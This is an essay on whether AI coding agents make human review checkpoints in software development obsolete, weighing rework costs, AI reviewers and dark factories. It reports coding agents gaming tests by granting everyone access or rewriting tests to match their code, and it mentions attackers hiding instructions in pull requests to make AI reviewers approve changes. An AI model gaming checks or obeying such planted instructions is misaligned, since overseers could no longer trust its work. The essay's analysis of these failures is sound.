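# Do cheap AI rewrites remove the case for human review checkpoints?

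## Code review, design documents and staged release

At a checkpoint in software development, a change waits for a person's judgement before it goes ahead. A colleague reads new code before it joins the product, other teams comment on a plan before anyone builds it, and an engineer watches a new version run for a few users before everyone gets it. These checks take time, and now that AI systems can rewrite code in minutes, some engineers conclude that much of the waiting is no longer useful. *The End of Code Review* (Martin Monperrus, 2026) calls human code review redundant. Whether that conclusion is right depends on what the checkpoints were meant to do.

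### One change from idea to users

Suppose an online shop stores one delivery address for each customer and wants to store several. It gives the job to a programmer on the accounts team. The job is larger than it sounds because the warehouse software, invoices and fraud checks all use the address, and other teams maintain those systems.

So the programmer starts with a design document, a written proposal that affected people comment on before the work begins. Many companies call it an RFC, short for "request for comments". It might run to five pages and cover the problem, the new way of storing addresses, the alternatives and why the author rejected them, and a plan for moving the old records. The warehouse team may object that its label printer can handle only one address per customer. Companies differ widely in who can stop the change at this step. Some name approvers who must agree to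 it. At others the comments are advice, and a manager or senior engineer settles the dispute. Most teams skip the document for small changes.

The programmer then writes the code in a separate copy of the program, where a mistake harms nobody. At this stage, only the programmer or a manager is likely to call the work off. The programmer also writes automated tests, which are short programs that run the code and compare the result with the right answer. For example, one might check what happens to a customer with no address, and another what happens when someone deletes the default address. A server runs these tests and all the older ones whenever the programmer uploads a new version, a practice called continuous integration. A failed test can block a change, though an administrator can usually override the block. The test is not a checkpoint, because people decided earlier what to test and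 nobody judges anything when it runs.

When the tests pass, the programmer opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others can check before it joins the main code. Its web page shows the old and new lines, the test results and a space for comments. In code review, someone other than the author reads the change and comments on it. The reviewer might ask why the code permanently erases an old address that last year's invoices still refer to. The author answers or fixes the code, and the reviewer looks again. A review generally takes between a few hours and a day, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), though Monperrus says useful comments usually take more than twenty-four hours to arrive, and sometimes days.

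A reviewer can withhold approval of a proposed change, but the project's settings determine whether that stops the change from being merged, or added to the main code. On GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code, a project's administrators can require one or more approvals before a merge. Otherwise, anyone with permission to write to the project can merge without approval. In open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, the person who looks after the project, called a maintainer, usually decides whether to merge.

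In some organisations, including banks and public agencies, a change approval board from outside the team must still authorise the merged change before it reaches users. Its members typically read a form describing the change, its risks and a plan for undoing it, and they can refuse or postpone the change. Many software companies have no such board.

In a staged release, the team gives the change to a few users or machines first and extends it to more only if nothing goes wrong. The shop might switch on the new address page for one customer in a hundred, then one in ten, then everyone. Meanwhile, the team monitors the system with charts and alarms for errors, slow pages and completed orders. The engineer on call for these alarms can halt the release at any stage, and some companies have software that halts it when errors pass a set limit. If failed orders climb, the engineer can order a rollback,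 which returns the running system to its earlier version.

After the rollback, the programmer has to fix the address code. Redoing work that turned out wrong is called rework. The loss from rework is the labour it takes, which is separate from the loss from parcels that went to the wrong house in the meantime.

### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s mostly worked alone and asked a colleague when they got stuck. Michael Fagan's 1976 paper *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described a much stricter procedure at IBM. An inspection team had about four members: the program's designer, the coder, a tester and a moderator, who ran the inspection and preferably came from an unrelated project, for objectivity. The inspection had five steps. The team heard an overview, each member studied the material alone, and then the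 team met to look for errors. The program's author then fixed the errors they had found, and the moderator checked that every error was fixed.

The meetings had firm rules. One member, usually the coder, talked through the design until the team had covered every piece of logic. When somebody spotted an error, the moderator noted its type and severity and moved on, because the meeting was for finding errors, not solving them. Sessions lasted no more than two hours, since most teams found fewer errors after that. If the repairs altered more than five per cent of the material, the whole team inspected all of it again. At the rates Fagan gave, a thousand lines of systems code took a team of four a combined 90 to 100 working hours.

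Fagan justified that expense by the rework it avoided. Repairs in the last half of the process took 10 to 100 times as much of programmers' time as early repairs, even before counting the cost of the machines. A piece of code could pass its "checkpoint", a term the 1976 paper already uses, only once someone had correctly fixed all its known errors. In one of Fagan's examples, two programmers at the insurer Aetna wrote an application of 4,439 statements with inspections added to their usual routine. They took 46.5 working days, including meetings, compared with the 62 predicted by the company's estimating software. This was a single small project measured against a forecast, and Fagan warned that the IBM results, too, might not hold in every situation.

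By the 1990s researchers were asking whether the review meeting was worth holding. Kamalı and colleagues recount that Votta found reviewers noticed most defects while preparing alone. Open-source programmers were scattered across the world and could not have met anyway. Contributors to the Linux kernel and the Apache web server posted a patch, a text file of proposed changes, to a mailing list. Anyone interested replied by email, the author revised the patch, and the maintainer decided when it was ready. But email made a review's progress hard to follow and left no orderly record.

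Web tools solved much of that. Google introduced an in-house tool, Mondrian, in 2006, and GitHub, which opened in 2008, made the pull request popular. Automated tests soon became part of the process. Vasilescu and colleagues, cited by Kamalı and colleagues, found continuous integration in more than 90% of the GitHub projects they analysed, so a reviewer often saw a change only after a machine had checked that it would build and run. Pull requests dropped Fagan's fixed roles and the moderator from another project, and may have a single reader from the author's own team. The software consultancy Thoughtworks, in *The code review is dead... long live the code review*, describes the pull request as the industry's default for quality control, mentorship and knowledge sharing over the last fifteen years.

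### RFCs, approval boards and continuous delivery

Design documents have a separate origin. In 1969 Steve Crocker, then a graduate student in Los Angeles, wrote the first "Request for Comments" (RFC) for the researchers building the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet. The modest title suited a group in which nobody had clear authority to set rules. The series continues, but an internet RFC today is normally the finished text, and people argue over earlier drafts. Programming-language projects, and later companies, adopted the name for a draft that people can still object to. Others, such as Google, call much the same thing a "design doc".

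Change approval boards originated in IT departments. In the late 1980s a British government agency began to publish the IT Infrastructure Library (ITIL), guidance on managing IT services that companies around the world adopted. ITIL included a "change advisory board", which brings together technical and business staff to weigh proposed changes. Under ITIL the board only advises a manager, but many organisations came to require its consent before releasing a change.

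Jez Humble and David Farley's 2010 book *Continuous Delivery* describes how a team can keep its software ready to release at any moment by sending every change through an automated series of builds, tests and trial installations. The team can then release a small change every day instead of a large bundle every few months. Staged release and rollback fit this method because it is easier to trace a fault to one small change, and to undo that change, than to pick apart a bundle of two hundred changes.

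### What coding agents do at the end of 2026

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes, runs and repairs code over many steps with little human direction. It runs a large language model in a loop. The model uses tools to open and edit files or to run commands and tests, reads the results, and tries again until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Well-known examples include Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot.

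The shop's programmer could now describe the new address page in a paragraph and leave the rest to an agent. The agent would find the files that deal with addresses, change them, write tests, fix whatever failed and open the pull request. It could also draft the design document.

Agents now commonly write the first draft of a code change. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports, from GitHub's own data, that more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. That came to 110 million pull requests in one month. The figure is a minimum because it covers only agents that GitHub can detect, and it counts pull requests, not lines of code, as Rojas (2026) points out in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. Figures for lines of code come from single companies.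 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. But an AI developer is not a typical employer of programmers, and nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

Rojas notes that an agent's pull request on GitHub goes through the same review and merge process as anyone else's, so a project that requires a person's approval also requires it for the agent's work. At Google, human developers review AI-generated code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*.

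But agents now also review pull requests. An AI reviewer is an AI system that comments on, approves or blocks a pull request. At Anthropic, one checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before the change can merge. Each team must again decide whether its AI reviewer can approve and block changes on its own or only leave comments for a human reviewer to weigh.

### What a checkpoint can be for

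Monperrus lists four goals commonly named in research on code review: finding defects, enforcing style and conventions, passing on knowledge, and keeping a team aware of how its code is changing. Software now handles most matters of style. Design documents, boards and staged releases have other purposes too, and a single checkpoint can serve several at once. By asking about the old invoices, the shop's reviewer exposed a defect and learned how the shop stores addresses. A checkpoint can also serve none of these purposes if the reviewer clicks "approve" without reading, which programmers call rubber-stamping.

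The purposes are these:

- Less rework: people notice a wrong turn early, before they have built much on top of it.
- Defects found: a second reader sees faults that the author and the tests missed.
- Oversight: an independent person can see what the author is doing, judge it and stop it.
- Knowledge: more than one person understands the code and the reasons behind it.
- Agreement: the teams that a change affects settle their differences before it reaches them.
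- Accountability: a named person or body has to answer for the change and bear the consequences.

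## The argument for dropping human checkpoints

Of all the purposes a checkpoint can have, saving rework is the one that coding agents have affected most. A team that can rebuild a feature before lunch has less reason to spend a week agreeing on the plan for it. In 2026 several engineers went further and argued that most of the waiting should go. Put together, their case has four steps:

1. Checkpoints exist mainly to avoid costly rework.
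2. AI has made rework cheap.
3. Machines can serve any other purpose that a checkpoint has.
4. So teams can drop the checkpoints.

No single author sets out the argument in exactly this way, and those who come closest rely on different steps. Step 3 is needed because of the word "mainly" in step 1. If checkpoints only saved rework, cheap rework would be reason enough to drop them. But a review can also expose defects or spread knowledge, which a quick rewrite doesn't do, so anyone making the argument also has to show that a machine can do these things.

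Many practitioners have written about this argument. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) gathers posts about it from blogs, LinkedIn and similar sites.

### When rebuilding takes minutes

Boris Tane's *The Software Development Lifecycle Is Dead* (2026) attributes the practice of fixing requirements in advance to the high cost of building software. A product manager used to write the requirements, engineers estimated the work, and the company froze the specification before anyone wrote code. "That made sense when building was expensive," Tane writes, because a team that needs weeks for each feature has to decide in advance which ones to build. Now an agent can produce a complete version in minutes, so the team can look at it, change its mind and try again, or ask for ten versions and keep the best. Tane thinks system design is going the same way, with engineers discovering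 a design while working with the agent instead of settling it beforehand.

Fagan used the same calculation to defend inspections at IBM. Late repairs took so much more work than early ones that a long meeting to prevent them saved work overall. Suppose one change in ten contains a mistake that a reviewer would catch, and each review takes half an hour. The team then spends five hours reviewing for every mistake it catches. That is worthwhile if the later repair would take two days, but not if an agent could do it in ten minutes. However, this calculation includes only labour, not the harm to users before the mistake is repaired.

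A team at OpenAI has come close to acting on this calculation. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product the team built with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, without any hand-written code. The engineers started with an empty project in late August 2025, and five months later they had about a million lines of code and roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. Three engineers did most of this, and the team later grew to seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but no second team built the product by hand for comparison.

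An engineer on this team describes a task in words and Codex writes the change. Codex then reviews its own work, asks other agents to review it, answers their comments and repeats the cycle until all the agent reviewers are satisfied. Often it merges the change itself. People may review pull requests but don't have to. Few checks can hold up a merge, and the team often deals with erratic test failures in a later run. Lopopolo's reason is that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Waiting delays every change, even though only the faulty ones need correcting.

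The team has since moved most human review to after the merge, Lopopolo said in an April 2026 interview, Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*. Lopopolo also said that each engineer had been getting through five to ten pull requests a day since January. Lopopolo reads a sample of the merged code to see where the agents are struggling, much as the technical head of a 500-person organisation might. The team also built Symphony, a system that hands tasks to agents and supervises them. When Symphony passes a pull request to a person, they either accept it or mark it for rework. If it is marked for rework, Symphony deletes the whole attempt and starts again, ideally after somebody has worked out what the agent was missing. LinearB, which sells tools to engineering teams, says in an article on Rob Zuber of the software-testing company CircleCI that reviewers who dislike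 an agent's change now also discard all of it instead of patching a few lines.

Corrections took a lot of effort at first, however. Lopopolo told Latent Space that for the first month and a half the work went ten times slower than doing it by hand. Later the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", because Codex copied the project's bad patterns along with the good ones. They eventually wrote their preferences down as mechanical rules and set agents to find and fix violations. So rewrites at OpenAI took little effort only after the engineers had put a good deal of work into the project's setup. The project was also brand new, with no old code or long-standing customers. Lopopolo warns that the results depend heavily on this project's structure and tools, and that others should not assume they will carry over without similar investment.

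### Testing code that nobody reads

Easy rework does not serve the purposes in step 3. The boldest attempt to have machines serve them came from StrongDM, whose software controls which of a company's systems each employee can access. In July 2025 StrongDM set up a team of three engineers. Justin McCarthy's *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026) gives two of the team's rules, that people must not write the code and that people must not review it. Programmers now call such an arrangement a "dark factory", after automated plants that can run with the lights off. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) points out how odd it is for a team building security software to treat human review as an obstacle and not a safeguard.

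The team soon found that ordinary tests could not replace the reviewer. For example, a test might check that a certain employee can open a certain file. An agent can pass this test by writing code that gives everyone access. It can also rewrite the test to match the code, because the tests usually sit in the same project.

StrongDM's answer was the "scenario", an end-to-end story about someone using the system. For example, a new employee joins the finance department and should be able to open the budget folder but not the payroll. The team often kept these scenarios outside the project so that the agent could not read them and tailor its code to them. Simon Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, compares them to a holdout set, the examples that researchers leave out of a machine-learning model's training so that they can test it on data it has not seen.

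Scenarios do not always have a simple right answer, so a language model judges the results. The team runs the software through all the scenarios many times and estimates the fraction of runs that would probably satisfy the user, which it calls "satisfaction". If the model approved 970 of 1,000 runs, satisfaction would be 97%. McCarthy does not say how high satisfaction had to be before StrongDM released anything.

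Running thousands of scenarios an hour was also difficult because StrongDM's software works with outside services such as Slack, Google Drive and the login service Okta, which limit how many requests a customer can send and may treat a flood of them as abuse. Testing certain failures on the real services would be dangerous too, so the team had agents build working copies of six services. According to Willison, who visited in October 2025, the agents worked from each service's public documentation. The engineers required each copy to work with the popular software libraries that programs use to connect to the real service. Simulated employees then repeatedly asked for access in a simulated Slack while the agents were still building the product.

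McCarthy says that such copies were always possible but never worth the money, and that engineers did not even propose them. At OpenAI, cheap code allows Lopopolo's team to let mistakes through and fix them afterwards, whereas it allowed StrongDM's team to do far more testing beforehand. That extra testing makes it more believable that machines can do a reviewer's job.

The scheme has limits. A copy of Slack made from documentation will presumably behave as documented, even where the real Slack may not. Language models both write the code and judge it. The factory also still depended on people to decide what the system should do and which situations it had to handle, as StrongDM explains on its company blog. They made those decisions before the agents started, and nobody looked at the finished code and asked a question that the scenarios had left out, the way the shop's reviewer asked about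 the invoices.

The method was also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI usage has room to improve. Willison estimates this at about $20,000 a month per engineer and finds the method far less interesting at that price.

McCarthy gives no figures for defects, security holes or failed releases, and the original team split up too soon to build a long record. Delinea, another security company, announced on 5 March 2026 that it had completed its purchase of StrongDM (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). The factory was still running a week later, when StrongDM added an entry to its *Weather Report* (2026), a log of the AI models it was using. By June, two of the three engineers, Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan, had left to start a company that helps others build dark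 factories, according to Commoncog's *Reflections on the Software Dark Factory Q&A*.

Monperrus argues for step 3 more systematically, by taking the goals of code review in turn. An agent can look for defects with the whole file, the test suite and the history of every function in view, while a person usually reads only the changed lines. It can also check names and conventions and look for known classes of security weakness. When a change merges, it can write an explanation for anyone who wants one, which Monperrus considers more reliable than a busy colleague's passing remarks. Human review takes 10 to 15 per cent of developers' working hours at large organisations, and Monperrus concludes that it is no longer worth that time for routine changes.

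The paper draws on existing research and reports no new experiment. Its main evidence on ability is SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair real faults that users have reported in open-source programs. The best scores rose from under 2% to more than 70% in about two years. These scores are good evidence for cheap rework but weaker evidence about review, because in SWE-bench somebody has already noticed and described the fault, and noticing faults is most of a reviewer's job. However, the paper also cites studies in which AI systems wrote review comments about as good as those of trained people.

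Monperrus also doesn't cover everything step 3 needs. The list of goals doesn't include settling a dispute like the warehouse team's over addresses, or giving an independent person the power to stop a change. Monperrus raises accountability as an objection and answers it partly by saying that review was never the right place for ethical scrutiny. Monperrus admits that a team that stops reviewing may lose the informal conversations that teach people how things are done, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for the loss.

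OpenAI's experience partly supports that last point. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) reports that new engineers on Lopopolo's team were speeding the team up within two weeks. But they could have done this by giving agents good instructions, without understanding much of the code. Osmani (2026), in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, warns that people who stop reading their software will stop understanding it.

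### Too much code to read, and better readers

Advocates tend to mix the argument about rework with two others that lead to the same conclusion. These arguments fail in different circumstances, so they are worth keeping separate.

One argument is that agents produce more changes than people can review. Tane imagines an agent that opens 500 pull requests a day for a team that can review perhaps ten. Monperrus adds that as agents write faster, the queue grows and review becomes more of a formality. If that is right, people cannot properly read every change, whatever a rewrite costs. That doesn't make the reading useless, though, and a team could equally respond by merging fewer changes.

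The other is that AI reviews better than people do. Monperrus notes that an agent reads as carefully at three on a Sunday morning as at any other time, and has no other work to fit reviews around. Companies are already selling AI review tools. *Who Approved This?* (2026) cites GitHub's September 2026 announcement that its Copilot reviewer could approve pull requests. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* that Anthropic launched a set of reviewing agents in November.

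If the online shop merges three changes a week, its programmers can easily read them all, so the volume argument doesn't apply, though the rework argument applies in full. At a bank that merges hundreds of changes a day, where one bad change to the accounts takes months to put right, the rework argument fails but volume is still a problem. If AI reviewers caught more mistakes than people, both companies would have a reason to use them, even if rewriting were as slow as it was in 1976. But if an AI reviewer can block a merge, changes still have to pass a gate, with an AI in place of the person.

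None of these authors drops code review solely because rework is cheap. Tane gives the cost of building as the reason for doing without fixed requirements, but Tane's reasons on pull requests are the length of the queue and agents' ability to check the work. McCarthy relies on scenarios. Even Lopopolo's remark about cheap corrections concerns a system in which agents produce far more than people can attend to. Lopopolo adds in the next sentence that the practice "would be irresponsible in a low-throughput environment", which would include a shop with three changes a week. Lopopolo does not explain why, but a likely reason is that a team with few changes loses little by waiting for review.

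### What the advocates would keep

Each of the advocates also leaves some decisions with people.

| Who | What would go | What people would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tane | Fixed requirements and pull requests | The aim of the work, and problems that are new or that the machines cannot resolve |
| Lopopolo | Compulsory review before a merge | What to build, and whether a new version goes out |
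| StrongDM | Writing and reading code | The aims, scenarios and constraints |
| Jain | Reading every changed line | The specification, and sensitive changes such as those to login code |
| Monperrus | Compulsory review of routine changes | High-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code |

Tane keeps staged release and calls monitoring the last line of defence. In Tane's version, unlike the shop's, no engineer would decide when to move from one stage to the next. Software would monitor the error rate, let in more users or roll the change back, and call a person only when something unfamiliar went wrong. Tane is also building a product called polylane, whose slogan is that nobody should be on call in 2026.

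At OpenAI, people still decide whether merged code reaches users. Lopopolo told Latent Space that a person starts each release and that a person must approve a smoke test, a quick trial of the main functions, before the new version goes out. A faulty change can therefore sit in the main code for a while without reaching anyone outside the team, which helps to explain why mistakes are so easy to correct there. Lopopolo also says that the team does not know whether a program written entirely by agents will keep a coherent design over several years, and that problems that are both hard and new still need people.

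Monperrus reserves human approval for changes where the stakes are high, the design is new, or the law requires a named person to answer for the result. Monperrus also concedes two weaknesses of AI review. A model may overlook the kinds of mistake it tends to make when writing code, and an attacker can hide instructions in a pull request, for example in a comment, telling the reviewing agent to approve the change. Monperrus says that no defence against this attack is complete, and that human reviewers are not vulnerable to it.

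These exceptions are hard to reconcile. Monperrus responds to the worry that agents will let a system's design decay by arguing that design documents and separate architecture reviews are the proper protection, and that reading individual changes never did much to prevent it. Tane, however, expects design before coding to fade away. Each author can do without one checkpoint partly because another remains, so removing everything on the combined list would leave a process that none of them recommends.

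Ankit Jain's *How to Kill the Code Review* proposes that people do their review before any code is written, by checking the specification, the plan and the acceptance criteria (the conditions the finished work must meet). Agents then write the code, which must pass tests fixed in advance. Because extra attempts now cost so little, several agents might attempt the same task, and the best result would go forward. Jain expects less of AI reviewers than Monperrus does, because a second agent has "the same blind spots" as the first, and prefers pass-or-fail checks. Changes to login code, database structure or the outside software that a program relies on would always go to a person.

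Jain is the founder and chief executive of Aviator, which sells tools to teams that work with coding agents. OpenAI sells Codex, and Taylor and Chauhan now sell dark factories. People with a product to sell have more reason to write about the projects that went well, though this doesn't make their reports false. The editor who published Jain's essay had just released an AI review tool, but he added a note saying that he was "not there yet".

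Jain later revised the case in Aviator's *I said code review was dead*, saying that teams can skip the old kind of review only if they have put something better earlier in the process. Jain calls accountability "currently unresolved" because when an agent's change breaks a running system, the person who instructed the agent takes the blame, which Jain considers inappropriate and unsustainable as agents do more of the work. Jain does not expect anyone to stop reviewing code overnight and says neither the tools nor the organisations are ready.

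The article also describes a trial at Aviator. The team spent two days writing and reviewing a specification with 65 acceptance criteria, and an agent then wrote about 6,000 lines of code from it. A second agent took six minutes to check the code against the criteria and found that 60 were met, four were not and one was partly met. The trial covered a single feature and made no comparison with ordinary review, and the check could find only faults that the criteria covered. According to Jain, reviewing the specification caught problems that would otherwise have meant "a full rework" after the code was written. That is Fagan's reason for a checkpoint, and Jain still found it worth two days of a team's time when an agent was doing the rewriting.

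## What a mistake costs beyond rewriting the code

Fagan in 1976 and Jain fifty years later both argued for checking early because of the labour a late repair would take. In the years between, programmers disagreed about how much labour that is. Their disagreement bears on two steps in the case against checkpoints: that checkpoints exist mainly to avoid laborious rework, and that AI has made rework easy.

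### Do late fixes cost more?

Barry Boehm, an engineer at the aerospace company TRW, published the best-known estimate in 1976 and repeated it in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. His chart plots the cost of fixing a mistake against the stage at which it is fixed. The cost rose about a hundredfold over the course of large projects and much less on small ones. The figures came from TRW, GTE, Bell Labs and IBM, and the IBM figures were Fagan's. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every later mention of the effect to Boehm's book or his related papers.

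The reasoning behind the curve is that later work builds on earlier decisions. If the online shop's specification allows each customer only one address, programmers will write hundreds of lines of code on that assumption, and then tests and a manual. Someone can fix the mistake in the first week by changing a sentence, but a year later they have to change everything that followed from it. In 2001 Boehm and Victor Basili, another software researcher, wrote that this effect had been a major reason for the industry's emphasis on thorough requirements and early checks. So the claim that checkpoints exist to avoid rework at least fairly describes what many companies believed when they set them up.

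Kent Beck argued in *Extreme Programming Explained*, published at the end of the 1990s, that good practice could flatten the curve. If programmers keep the design simple, run automated tests constantly and tidy the code as they go, a change in the second year need not take much more work than one in the first. It then makes sense to put off decisions until the team knows more. Tane argues against fixed requirements in much the same way, but relies on coding agents instead of good habits.

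But Beck kept review. Extreme Programming teams work in pairs at one computer, so one programmer reads each line as the other types it. The method also did not flatten the cost curve on every project. Menzies and colleagues mention one with 50 people and half a million lines of code, whose members reported that rework grew more expensive as the system grew. Their exact figures are not available.

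Laurent Bossavit, a French programmer and consultant, traced the citations for the claim that late fixes cost more in *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*. He found that many led only to other citations or to very little data. Menzies and colleagues found similar problems in a NASA report that listed nine "studies" of the rising cost. Only Boehm's book used data from real projects. Four of the nine were invented examples, and one gave a thousandfold increase with no source. Yet the small group of working programmers that Menzies and colleagues surveyed agreed more strongly with this rule about late fixes than with any of the ten others.

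The curve could be right even if it is poorly cited, so Menzies and colleagues also looked for the effect in the records of 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. The median project had six people and lasted 61 days, and the projects included online shops, banking systems and medical devices. Developers logged their time by the minute and noted the phases in which each defect was introduced and removed. The researchers divided the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects found, so their figures cover finding a defect, fixing it and checking the fix.

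| Where the mistake began | Median time to resolve it early | Median time to resolve it late |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 minutes, in requirements review | 24 minutes, in tests of single parts |
| Requirements | 13 minutes, in requirements review | 24 minutes, in tests of the whole system |
| Design | 11 minutes, in design review | 14 minutes, in trials with users |
| Code | 10 minutes, in code review | 16 minutes, in trials with users |

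Only the threefold rise for planning mistakes was statistically significant. The slowest repairs showed a similar increase. One requirements mistake in ten took more than 42 minutes to resolve at the first review, and one in ten took more than 126 minutes in whole-system tests. That increase is worth avoiding, but it is far less than a hundredfold.

The study has limits that matter for checkpoints. All 171 projects used the Team Software Process, in which developers check their own work against a list of their usual mistakes before colleagues do a Fagan-style inspection. The teams removed 44% of their defects before they started coding. Late repairs may have been quick because the inspections had already removed the mistakes that would have taken longer to fix later. Menzies and colleagues also counted only labour, did not consider how serious each defect was, and had no data from after delivery.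 They conclude that the effect is not universal, but allow that it may persist in very large systems or in basic design decisions that much else depends on.

Before coding agents existed, a coding mistake found late on an ordinary small project took about six minutes longer to resolve than one found early, so agents have little extra time to save there. If quick rework were reason enough to stop inspecting code, many of these teams could have stopped by 2014, unless the inspections were what kept the repairs short. Agents make the largest difference where rework was still slow, such as when a team has built a whole feature on the wrong idea.

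### The rest of the bill

Suppose the shop's reviewer never asks about the old invoices. The shop releases the new code, which permanently erases each address a customer replaces. An agent can rewrite the faulty code in minutes, but the shop still has other problems to deal with.

After a rewrite, the tests run automatically, but the person who approved the old code has to read the replacement. They have more to read when an agent rewrites the whole feature than when it changes three lines. A team that throws away entire attempts, as Lopopolo's does, has to repeat this review each time, unless it has stopped reading the code.

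By then the warehouse and invoice teams may have built programs that depend on the new way of storing addresses. Agents can edit those programs too, which saves work, but each team still has to hear about the change, decide what it wants and choose when to release its own version. A courier company that connects to the shop's system will make its changes on its own schedule.

The fault may also go unnoticed for a long time, because nothing crashes when an old address disappears. The shop might first learn of it when a tax inspector asks for last year's invoices. Large companies can also miss faults for months. Office365ITPros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) describes a nine-month gap in the data collected by one of Microsoft's security products, which could have let attackers work without setting off its alerts. The article suggests that either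 the monitoring was inadequate or nobody acted on it. An agent might have written the repair quickly, but it couldn't start until somebody knew that something was wrong.

AI can shorten this delay in some cases. Tane wants monitoring data to go straight to the agent that made the change, so the agent can spot and repair the fault without waiting for an engineer to look at a chart. This should work well for errors and slow pages. It is less promising for the erased addresses, because someone would first have to think of counting them.

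Finally, a fault does damage until it is fixed, so the total depends on how long it takes to notice and how long it takes to repair. Fast repair therefore helps mainly teams that find their mistakes quickly. Suppose a fault costs the shop $100 an hour. If nobody notices for 30 days and a programmer then takes 16 hours to fix it, the damage is $73,600. An agent that fixes it in half an hour reduces that by only about 2%, to $72,050. If an alarm goes off after ten minutes instead, the damage is about $1,617 with the programmer and $67 with the agent.

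### When a checkpoint pays for itself

These costs can go into a simple rule. A checkpoint is worth having if

p × d × (R + L) > K

where:

- p is the chance that a change contains a serious mistake;
- d is the chance that the checkpoint catches it;
- R is the extra cost of rewriting if the mistake comes to light late, including new checks and changes to other teams' programs;
- L is the damage before anyone discovers it;
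- K is the cost of the checkpoint, including the cost of waiting.

The left side is the average loss that the checkpoint prevents per change. In an invented example, one change in twenty contains a serious mistake, a reviewer catches 40% of those, and each review costs $60. A late rewrite costs an extra $4,000 before agents and $50 with them. The shop is considering review for changes to page layout, where a mistake does about $200 of damage, and for changes to the code that sends refunds, where a mistake does $50,000.

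| Change | R | L | Loss prevented per review | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page layout, before agents | $4,000 | $200 | $84 | $60 |
| Page layout, with agents | $50 | $200 | $5 | $60 |
| Refund code, before agents | $4,000 | $50,000 | $1,080 | $60 |
| Refund code, with agents | $50 | $50,000 | $1,001 | $60 |

The reviewers catch 20 serious mistakes in a thousand layout changes. With agents, each catch saves $250, so the shop spends $60,000 on review to save $5,000 and should stop reviewing these changes. The reviewers also catch 20 mistakes in a thousand changes to the refund code, but these would have cost about a million dollars. The shop should keep reviewing that code even if rewriting were free.

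With these values for p, d and K, review pays whenever a late mistake costs more than $3,000 in total. Cheap rewriting can therefore change the decision only where the damage, excluding the cost of the rewrite, is below $3,000. A good deal of everyday work will meet that condition, and the engineers who want fewer checkpoints have a strong case there.

The result also depends on the other numbers. If a tired reviewer catches one serious mistake in fifty instead of two in five, each review of the refund code saves only about $50, which is less than it costs. A large L is therefore a reason for a careful review, not a cursory one. AI can also lower K. If an agent's summary let a person check a page layout properly for $4, that review would become worth keeping.

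Nobody at the shop would know these numbers precisely, and L is the hardest to estimate because the worst mistakes are rare. An average is also a poor guide when one mistake could bankrupt the company, because the company would not survive to spread that loss over later changes. Some of the damage falls on customers, so a team that counts only its own losses will set L too low and drop too many checks.

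Checkpoints also overlap, so a reviewer deserves credit only for the mistakes that the tests and later steps would have missed. Staged release can lower L by exposing fewer users. Damage can continue after a mistake is discovered, so a careful estimate of L would include losses until the repair is in place. The rule also leaves out a checkpoint's other purposes, such as spreading knowledge, settling a dispute between teams or letting an independent person stop the work. A review of page layouts that fails the test at $5 might still be worth $60 to a shop training a new programmer.

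### What a rollback cannot undo

In many of the cases where L is large, restoring the code does not undo the harm. If the shop's new page has an ugly button, a rollback removes the button and little harm remains. If faulty code has sent 3,000 customers their refunds twice, a rollback stops further payments but doesn't recover the money. The shop has to ask customers to return it, and some will have spent it.

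Deleted records can be recovered only if another copy exists. Leaked data is worse, because nobody can make a stranger forget a list of home addresses or prove that the stranger has deleted every copy. An interface, the agreed way for one program to send requests to another, becomes hard to change once other software depends on it. If a shop changes the format of the addresses it sends and a courier company writes software that expects the new format, the shop can restore the old one in a minute, but doing so will break the courier's system.

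Even an ordinary rollback can put stored data at risk. Suppose the shop's new address page is live for an hour, and in that time 500 customers each save three addresses. The old program can store only one per customer. The shop can go back to the old code, but it must choose which addresses to keep or write a program to preserve the others. Engineers therefore often change stored data in small steps, so that the old and new programs can both read the records for a while.

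A team deciding where to keep a checkpoint should consider how much harm a faulty change could do before anyone notices, as well as how long the code would take to rewrite. For example, a three-line change to the refund code may deserve more attention than three thousand lines of page layout.

### Microsoft's four-month-old mistake

Restoring recent code did not help during a Microsoft outage in November 2026. Just after 8pm New York time on 11 November, Microsoft's systems automatically moved traffic from Teams, its chat and video-call service, onto servers that also handled Outlook email, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026). These servers were part of the gateway through which users reach Microsoft 365.

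*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the preliminary report that Microsoft gave its customers on 15 November. The servers were running a July update that contained a hidden fault. Under certain heavy loads, parts of a Windows process competed for the same resource until the server ran out of processing power and memory. An unrelated problem had already taken nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity out of service. When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to a healthy one, which then hit the same fault. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

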